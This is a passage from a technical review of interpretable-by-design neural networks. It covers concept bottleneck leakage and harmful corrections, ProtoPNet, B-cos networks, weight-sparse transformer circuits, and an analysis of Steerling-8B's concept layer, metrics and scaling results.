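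The remaining rows show that the pattern of labeling errors matters more than their number. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that wrong labels do no harm on average if:

E[(c̃ − c*) · aⱼ] = 0

for every concept and every embedding coordinate aⱼ, where c̃ is the label used in training and c* is the true one. Random errors meet this condition because they are unrelated to the embedding. But if the labeling program reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors depend on what the embedding contains, and the concept layer learns to detect water under the name "boat".

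Faithful concepts do not prevent leakage either. The concepts in the first row were perfect, but a separate measure showed that the trained label layer used extra information in the concept scores.

### Whether some leakage is necessary

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. If the list for an animal classifier leaves out scales, a model restricted to the list will have trouble recognizing reptiles. The missing information still has to reach the label predictor, so the aim should be to control how it gets there.

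The proposal distinguishes the part of the model's representation that a correction changes from a residual, R, that it leaves unchanged. Leakage is "benign" if two conditions approximately hold. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain all the information about the label that the input provides beyond the named concepts (I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)). Localization requires each concept's information about the label to be in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, which is the label loss after replacing every concept with its true value.

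The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which adds a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73.3% when trained with L_int. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model and, unlike similar hybrids trained without L_int, improved when given corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights of the two label layers. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights were on the same inputs as the independent model's five largest, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. The overlap between two independent models trained from different random starts was 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore questions why one model should be called interpretable and not the other.

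The weights are weaker evidence than they appear, because hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The side channel must matter a great deal, since the accuracy gain of almost 26 points has no other obvious source. For many birds, the named concepts therefore cannot explain why the hybrid chose the right species.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. This confuses explaining a model's prediction with explaining what determines the correct answer. A hard, independently trained bottleneck cannot account for everything that determines a bird's species, but its prediction follows entirely from the concepts it shows, so a user can check it completely, even when it is wrong. The hybrid sacrifices this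 property for accuracy.

Which of these matters more depends on the use. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train classifiers on the true concepts. If even a complex classifier does badly, and no further concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model with that data. This advice is sensible for the cancer example, where the doctor's corrections are a safeguard. For identifying birds, a more accurate model with partial explanations may well be better.

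### Corrections that make predictions worse

The case for benign leakage also depends on whether the two conditions make corrections safe. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved in October that they do not. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper.

They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the average label loss after the correction minus the average loss before it:

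η(S) = R_S − R_∅

The theorem states that for any ε > 0 and any M, there is a case in which localization holds exactly, sufficiency fails by less than ε, and correcting the concepts causes harm greater than M. This sharpens a caveat in Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier paper that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the label layer might use them badly.

The harm can arise when the side channel has learned to make up for errors in the concepts. Suppose a model computes an arthritis grade by adding the value for "bone spur" to one unnamed number. On one type of X-ray, it misses the spur and outputs 0 instead of 1, but training has compensated by raising the unnamed number from 1 to 2, so the total is still the correct grade of 2. When a radiologist corrects the concept to 1, the unnamed number stays at 2 and the grade becomes 3.

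L_int trains the model only on cases where every concept has its true value, whereas a real user would probably correct a few concepts and stop. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a loss, L_mono, for corrections made one at a time. During training it picks a random set S of corrected concepts and one more concept i to correct, and penalizes any increase in the label loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)]

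This penalty adjusts the side channel and the label layer but does not directly change the concept predictions. If it did, training could reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

The first experiment used artificial data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen missing ones, and checked all 120 orders in which a user could correct the five. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a point at which the corrections made so far did harm. L_int made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding L_mono reduced the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

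For the bird photographs, they drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts from the full set of 312 and sampled 512 correction orders for each. The results were:

- With neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. L_int changed this to a reduction of 0.0019.
- With L_int alone, 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful state, and the worst partial harm averaged 0.0054.
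- With both losses, 51.4% of the orders included a harmful state, and the worst partial harm averaged 0.0004.
- Label accuracy stayed close to 78% throughout. The error in the concept predictions was 0.1410 with neither loss, 0.1558 with L_int and 0.1461 with both.

Harm was greater for lists that left out more of the information needed to identify the species. Half of the orders remained harmful even with both losses, but an order counts as harmful if it increases the average loss at all, and the remaining increases were very small. An average can also hide larger harms to individual images. Corrections that help on average may still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular bird, and the user making them has no way of knowing.

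L_mono trains the label layer to handle a side channel that stays fixed during a correction. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the correction change the side channel. Its model uses a joint normal distribution to learn how the unnamed numbers vary together with the concepts. When a user corrects a concept, the model moves the average of each related unnamed number to its expected value given the correction. In the arthritis example, if the unnamed number is usually 1 when there is a spur and 2 when the model misses one, correcting the concept would pull the number back toward 1.

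Marcou and colleagues tested the model on concept lists cut from 112 to 22 for birds and from 85 to 9 for animals. The model was more accurate than bottlenecks without a side channel, and correcting concepts still helped. The unnamed numbers still have no stated meaning, so a user can see that a correction changed them but not what the change represents.

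## Prototypes, input-aligned layers and sparse weights

Some designs constrain how the network computes, so they don't need a list of named concepts as concept bottlenecks do. Prototype networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The layers of a B-cos network combine into one set of weights for each input. Weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that people can trace some of them by hand. In all of these designs, someone still has to work out what the readable parts mean.

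The survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues groups designs under five principles, which can overlap.

| Principle | What the designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Use operations with a clear mathematical meaning | B-cos networks |
| Concept alignment | Tie internal variables to concepts that people understand | Concept bottlenecks |
| Representational decomposability | Keep different kinds of information in separate parts of the representation | Backpack models, which store several fixed vectors per word for its different senses and predict from a weighted sum of them |
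| Explicit modularization | Divide the network into modules and send each input to a few of them | Mixture-of-experts models |
| Latent sparsity induction | Train an otherwise standard network to use few connections or activations | Weight-sparse transformers |

Prototype networks, developed mainly for images, are not in this list. Their last step is a weighted sum of similarity scores, so they fit best under functional transparency. According to the survey, a structural property such as sparsity does not guarantee that features have a clear meaning, and researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

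### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with one vector in each cell. A prototype is a vector of the same length that stands for a typical part of one species, such as the head of a red-bellied woodpecker. If d² is the squared distance between a cell's vector and a prototype, their similarity is:

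similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at a squared distance of 0, 4.6 at 0.01 and 0.7 at 1. A prototype's score for the whole image is its highest similarity to any of the 49 cells. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the species' head prototype scored 6.5 and its wing prototype 4.4.

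Training has three stages:

1. The convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other species. Besides penalizing wrong labels, the loss pulls at least one cell of each image toward a prototype of the right species and pushes all of its cells away from the prototypes of other species.
2. The software replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of the same species. Every prototype then corresponds to a real image patch that a user can look at.
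3. The last layer learns new weights, with a penalty that drives the negative ones toward zero. A prediction then depends mostly on what the bird resembles and little on what it does not.

Chen and colleagues proved that the replacement in the second stage cannot change predictions that were correct by a wide enough margin, provided it moves the prototypes only slightly. With ten prototypes per species, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 3.5 percentage points lower and 2.9 points higher than that of the corresponding ordinary network, depending on which convolutional network it used.

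A user can see which training patches counted toward a species, how similar each one was to part of the image, and how much weight it had. The user can't see why the convolutional network gives certain patches similar vectors. A cell's vector can also reflect pixels outside the patch the user sees, because convolutional layers combine information from neighboring areas.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but not that a prototype represents what a person sees in the patch.

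### When the network and the eye disagree

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that two kinds of barely visible change greatly affect ProtoPNet's similarity scores, so its measure of similarity differs from people's.

They first added faint noise to parts of test images to move a prototype's best match somewhere else, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with a higher score than before. The network still identified the species correctly. They tried this on 200 images for each of two networks, using the five highest-scoring prototypes of each image. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the images for one network and 93.0% for the other. This shows that the explanations can fail, but such noise is unlikely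 to occur by chance, so the figures don't measure how often they fail without it.

In the other, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. Something similar could happen if a developer collected images from several sources. One of the resulting networks identified 80.2% of the birds when the test images had the same pattern of compression, but only 44.8% when none of them were compressed. The network had evidently learned to use the faint marks that compression leaves. Its explanations correctly showed which vectors were close to each other, but they were misleading about why, because they paired bird parts with similar-looking bird parts. A user would have concluded that the network recognized the birds by their heads and wings.

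Hoffmann and colleagues tried to repair both problems. Training one network on deliberately altered images cut the noise's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0%, but also lowered accuracy on normal images from 75.8% to 56.3%. The repair for the JPEG problem, compressing a random half of the training images, worked better. Accuracy was 74.7% with the earlier pattern of compression and 76.3% without compression, and the similarity scores became more stable, though not completely. This repair only works if the developer already suspects that compression is a problem.

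*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation of what each learned prototype responds to. Although the model is interpretable by design, this explanation is post-hoc, so it needs its own test of faithfulness.

### B-cos networks

An ordinary neuron computes the dot product of its weights and its input. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1 and multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine between weights and input:

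B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the scaled weight vector and B is a number that the designer chooses. If B is 2, an input of length 1 produces 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when its cosine with the weights is 0.6, and 1 when it points the same way as the weights. The output cannot exceed the input's length, and equals it only when the input and weights are perfectly aligned. Training rewards a high output for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to line up with patterns typical of that class.

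For any given input the cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of rescaled weights. Two layers therefore combine into one matrix:

a = W₁(x) x

y = W₂(a) a = W₂(a) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

Suppose B is 2 and the input is (1, 1). The first layer has two neurons, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine is 0.707 for both, so each outputs 0.707. The second layer has one neuron, with weights (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (0.707, 0.707) is 0.99 and the cosine is also 0.99, so the output is 0.98. Multiplying the rescaled weights gives:

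W(x) = 0.99 × (0.6 × 0.707, 0.8 × 0.707) = (0.42, 0.56)

The two inputs contribute 0.42 and 0.56, which add up to exactly 0.98. The same calculation works for any number of layers.

### What an exact summary leaves out

The weights (0.42, 0.56) are exact for the input (1, 1), but they do not predict what happens when the input changes.

| Change to the input (1, 1) | Effect if the weights stayed fixed | Actual effect on the output |
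|---|---|---|
| Set the first number to 0 | −0.42 | −0.34 |
| Set the second number to 0 | −0.56 | −0.62 |
| Raise the first number very slightly | +0.42 per unit | +0.21 per unit |

The predictions fail because changing the input also changes the cosines, and therefore the weights. The weight on the first number depends partly on the second number, and the summary does not show this dependence.

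An exact sum is also weak evidence that the contributions are right. For any function f with a single output and any nonzero input x, the weights f(x) x / ‖x‖² reproduce the output exactly. In the example, these weights are (0.49, 0.49), which also add up to 0.98 but assign both inputs equal contributions. The B-cos weights are more plausible as an explanation because they come from the network's own layers.

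In an image classifier, a reader can see how much each pixel contributed to a score for one image, but not how the network arrived at the weights behind those contributions or what weights it would use for another image. The same calculation works for neurons inside the network. Böhle and colleagues found neurons that respond to wheels or eyes, and several that respond to watermarks, but they had to identify these by looking at examples. In a prototype network built from B-cos layers, the calculation could trace a match back to specific pixels. *COMIX* (2025) is a prototype method that draws on B-cos networks.

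Switching four standard networks to B-cos layers changed their accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, by between −1.9 and +0.6 percentage points. Training and running the networks took up to 60% longer.

### Converting existing networks to B-cos

A ReLU network also reduces to one matrix for each input, but with an added term: y = W(x)x + b(x). The term b(x) comes from biases, the constants that ordinary layers add, and the matrix alone does not account for it. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) therefore converts trained networks by deleting the biases, raising B from 1 to 2 and fine-tuning. In one network, deleting the biases hardly affected accuracy but greatly improved the explanations. When the network was given a grid of several images, the share of positive contributions that fell on the correct image was 87.6% without biases and 47.2% with them.

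Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than their originals. The largest loss was 3.6 points, in the network that had started with the highest accuracy. On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they matched the accuracy of those networks in about a fifth of the training time.

Arya and colleagues also converted the image encoder of CLIP, which makes the method relevant to embeddings. Comparing an image with a fixed text embedding, such as that of "A photo of a cow", adds only one more linear step, so the pixel contributions can explain the similarity score, but the text encoder remains unexplained. With the encoder's normal image embedding, the contributions were scattered across the picture. They became much more concentrated when Arya and colleagues replaced that embedding with an average weighted toward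 the parts of the image most similar to the text, but they then explained a different score from the one the encoder normally produces.

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to BERT and similar text encoders, combining the conversion with fine-tuning for a classification task. BERT's accuracy fell by about 1 point on two datasets and by 4.2 points on movie reviews. Individual token contributions scored better than post-hoc attributions on tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

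Strong alignment can make a text model rely on fewer words, including misleading ones. In a hate-speech dataset, 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" had the positive label. An ordinary BERT model gave that label to 53% of them, a B-cos model with B = 1.5 to 57%, and one with B = 2.5 to 74%. A faithful explanation can help someone notice this bias, but the B-cos design that provides the explanation also made the bias worse here. The experiments cover only encoders that classify texts, not models that generate them.

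A more recent model from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where B-cos networks originated, uses a small network to translate the vectors of image patches into labeled concepts, according to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026). This puts the model closer to concept bottlenecks.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Even if only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active, they may still interact in complicated ways. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing most of a model's weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions are sparse too.

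In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, meaning a small set of nodes that can do the task without the rest of the model. A node is roughly a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. They removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the error below a fixed limit, freezing each removed node at its average value. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights that connect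 two nodes) as those from dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

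Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text, so longer text dilutes it. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and the full model did fail. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Unlike a B-cos summary, this explanation correctly predicted behavior on new inputs.

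People can read the connections in these models, but they have to infer the nodes' meanings from examples. Gao and colleagues did this for three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of its four main components, so most of those components' connections serve some other purpose. Some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

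Sparsity also makes models less capable. At a fixed total size, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Larger models improved on both measures, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026, and noted that sparse training needs much more computation than ordinary training. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

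### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They also ran hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other, and trained them to produce the dense model's output. If this works well enough, researchers can study the sparse model in place of the dense one.

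They describe their results as preliminary. The dense model does not compute its output through the sparse one, so this is a post-hoc explanation. Each bridge is a form of sparse autoencoder, so accurate translation between the two models does not prove that they work the same way.

### Whether the circuits describe the full model

In a weight-sparse model, only the sparsity is built in. Circuits are found after training, so they are post-hoc explanations and may be unfaithful. Jacob Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using small models trained on simple stories. The circuits were usually smaller than those in a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found, but several results cast doubt on their faithfulness.

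One task was to continue a sentence such as "when mia was at the park" with "he" or "she", and about 10 nodes were enough to do it. Drori then changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, which makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Evidently, removing nodes can create an ability as well as isolate an existing one.

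An attention head that focused on the name in the full model gave every word equal weight in the circuit for the ordinary version of the task. Some nodes in other circuits also responded to different things before and after the search.

Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On these, a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet the search often found circuits that followed the second rule and almost always got the same-gender sentences wrong.

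Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this produced smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit has better support, since its prediction held in the full model. Drori blames the search method for these failures and draws no conclusion about sparse training. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also tests the extraction method, using dense and sparse models trained in the same way.

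Researchers can also study the weights without searching for a circuit. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to help test whether individual weights have an understandable role across all of the training data, and concludes that they do. This avoids the errors that come from removing nodes, but knowing what each weight does is not enough to explain how thousands of them work together.

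## A language model trained with a concept layer: Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters, trained from the start to express its internal state partly in named concepts. It has 33,732 of these concepts, compared with 112 in the bird-identification models that Koh and colleagues built. The company Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026 with a short announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues later described the training in detail.

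At each position in a text, a language model computes a dense vector called the hidden state. The model's output layer is a linear classifier that scores each token in the vocabulary using a separate list of weights. Steerling-8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, which are no easier to interpret than those in an ordinary embedding. Guide Labs therefore put a concept layer between the hidden state and the output layer so that a user can divide each token's score among concepts.

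### Building and testing the concept library

Training such a layer requires texts with concept labels, so Guide Labs built a labeling system called Atlas. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. A language model tagged each chunk with short phrases describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that a language model rated as incoherent. The language model then wrote a name and description for each remaining cluster, and Atlas merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, to which Guide Labs added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to alignment.

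A smaller network, built on a dense text encoder, learned to predict these concepts and labeled all 11 billion chunks of the training data. On new texts, a language model rated the relevance of its labels at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.50 for concepts that came directly from the original tags.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognize the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that occur unusually often in its chunks, and nine annotators tried to name the concept from those words alone. The annotators said that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent in 17%.

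Eight annotators then rated how well different names fit the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less. In this small sample, the Atlas names were rated at least as good as human ones. But the study tested the library, not the model, so it doesn't show that a variable in Steerling-8B becomes active when its concept is present, or that the variable carries no other information.

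### How the layer divides a score

Let h be the hidden state. A small network computes an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each known concept, meaning each concept in the library. Another computes an activation uⱼ for each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and which the model learns for itself. Every concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The layer computes:

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ

û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ

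ε = h − k̂ − û

Here k̂ is the part of the hidden state that the known concepts supply, û is the part that the unknown concepts supply, and ε is the residual. If W_y is the output layer's list of weights for token y, the token's score is:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Each concept's share of the score is its activation times the dot product of its vector with W_y. If "criminal law" has an activation of 0.9 and its vector has a dot product of 2 with the weights for "court", the concept adds 1.8 to the score for "court". The final model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

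The shares always add up to the score, but only because the residual is the part of the score that the concepts don't supply. They would still add up if the concept vectors were random. For a token with a score of 8, the residual is 1 if the concepts supply 7, and it would be 11 if random concepts supplied −3.

The three parts also add up to h itself, so in ordinary use the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the concept layer. If a user sets the activation of "criminal law" to 0 and the software recomputes the residual, the residual gains the 1.8 that the concept lost, and the score doesn't change. The edit has an effect only if the software keeps the residual at its old value. Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic methods is whether changing a readable component changes the output, and Steerling-8B passes it only when the residual is held fixed in this way.

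Guide Labs' earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only k̂ + û to the output layer, so every prediction went through the known and unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, on which random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy leveled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. They kept the residual because of this loss.

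The finished Steerling-8B may rely on the residual less than that experiment suggests. When Guide Labs removed the residual after training, the model's performance on several benchmarks changed only slightly.

### Training losses and protection against leakage

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which means that it learns by filling in missing tokens. During training, software replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model predicts the originals. To write text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills them in step by step, and moves on to the next block. Guide Labs trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on 150 billion more from a different mixture of sources, a stage called mid-training. The main training loss has four parts with equal weights:

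L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

- L_LM penalizes wrong predictions of the masked tokens.
- L_concept penalizes wrong concept predictions. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once, 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is its activation at masked token t. With two such tokens and activations of 0.5 and 0.2, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.
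- L_rec trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the correct known concepts leave out of the hidden state.
- L_indep penalizes covariance between k̂ and û, to discourage the unknown concepts from repeating information in the known ones.

Training also randomly drops some of the residual, so the output layer cannot rely on it completely.

The main protection against leakage is teacher forcing, which randomly replaces the model's concept activations with the labels before they reach the output layer. The labels carry no hidden information from the model, so the output layer cannot learn to use any from them. The probability of replacement started at 100% and fell to 50% by the midpoint of training. In a smaller model, reducing it to zero during pretraining barely affected language ability but made the concept vectors match their names much less well, with a score of about 2.6 out of 5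 instead of 3.7.

The model has to learn to work with its own predictions because labels are not available when people use it. Guide Labs reduced the probability of using labels to zero during mid-training and kept it there during instruction tuning, the stage that taught the model to follow requests. To compensate, Guide Labs dropped the residual more often and added a penalty for covariance between the residual and the known concepts.

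These measures do not rule out leakage. The activations can take any value between 0 and 1, so they can leak as other soft bottlenecks do. L_indep detects only linear relationships between the known and unknown parts, so it would miss a "sports" activation that also signals gender if the unknown part carries no gender signal. Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores address this kind of problem, but Guide Labs' four interpretability measures include no equivalent.

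### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues measured how well the layer detects concepts, how separate its known and unknown parts are, how much of each score comes from concepts, and how well the concept vectors match their names. All four improved with compute in their smaller models. The table compares the results for Steerling-8B with predictions from those smaller models, based on compute alone.

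| Measure | Predicted | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept Contribution (higher is better, maximum 1) | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known Concept Alignment (higher is better, maximum 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts, because a model could get a similar value without reading the text. In a test on new chunks, the labeling network assigned about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would also have an average loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' announcement reports better evidence, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. AUC is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text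 without it.

After mid-training, the independence loss was lower than one formula predicted but much higher than the 0.62 that a second formula predicted. The second formula treats model size and the amount of training data separately, and it fits the small models better. Instruction tuning then nearly doubled the loss. It is therefore doubtful that the known and unknown parts reliably become more separate as models grow.

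For Known Concept Alignment, a language model rates how well a concept's name matches the tokens whose scores the concept's vector raises most. The average rating of 3.77 suggests that most vectors favor at least some relevant words. The metric does not test whether the concept becomes active in the right contexts.

### What Concept Contribution counts

Concept Contribution is the measure that seems to show how much of a prediction the concepts explain. It is the average over predictions of:

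(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The numerator of Concept Contribution includes the unknown concepts as well as the known ones. Suppose the known concepts add 2 to a token's score, the unknown concepts add 5 and the residual adds 1. Concept Contribution is then 7/8 = 0.875, close to Steerling-8B's 0.876, although the known concepts supply only a quarter of the score. Guide Labs' announcement gives a similar figure of over 84%, which also combines known and unknown concepts, so neither figure measures how much the known concepts contribute on their own.

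L_rec also makes a high value easier to reach, because it trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the labels don't cover. A model could therefore score close to 1 while barely using its named concepts.

Another problem is that the measure takes absolute values, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the known concepts add 10, the unknown concepts subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 20/21, or about 0.95, even though the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

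People can try to interpret the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. These names are post-hoc, like the labels of a sparse autoencoder's features, and need the same kind of testing.

### Testing the claim of a fixed cost

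Ismail and colleagues compared models with and without a concept layer at three sizes and wrote in 2025 that interpretability "behaves like a fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues similarly wrote in a web summary of the later study that interpretable models follow ordinary ones "with the same slope and a small constant gap".

In the later study, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family, they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets, then estimated the lowest achievable loss at each budget and the model size that achieves it. They fitted power laws to these estimates. The power law for loss is loss = a × C^α, where C is compute and α is the exponent. If two families have the same exponent, the percentage gap between their losses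 stays constant as compute increases. In a separate fit, they estimated the floor, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The table gives 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Family | Exponent for loss | Exponent for best model size | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
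| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 (no interval given) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In both pairs, the loss falls faster with compute when the model has a concept layer, and the intervals for the slopes do not overlap. According to these exponents, ten times as much compute lowers the loss of left-to-right models by 12.9% without the concept layer and 14.9% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are 11.5% and 15.3%. The gap in loss between models with and without the layer therefore narrowed over the range tested, which is a better result for Guide Labs than a constant gap.

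It is unclear how much of this would continue in larger models. Madsen and colleagues point out that every model has the same concept library, which makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B. The library therefore holds back small models most, and the steeper slopes may mainly reflect this disadvantage shrinking as models grow. The estimated floors are also hard to believe, since they imply that adding a concept layer would eventually lower the loss by about 0.7. Their intervals are so wide that the data provide little evidence about the long run.

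The compute budgets behind these fits cover a 17-fold range without concepts and a 31-fold range with them, much less than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and Guide Labs did not train a matching model without the concept layer. The results show no sign of a growing penalty in small models, but they don't measure the penalty at eight billion parameters.

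The loss predicted from the small models was fairly close to Steerling-8B's measured loss of 2.72. The formula with a floor predicted 2.61, while a simple power law predicted 2.25. The gap between 2.61 and 2.72 means that the model gave the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted, as a geometric average. Developers can therefore forecast the loss of a large concept model from small ones, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the concepts increase the loss, because all the models in it had them.

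### Comparison with other models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, measured before instruction tuning.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
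| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

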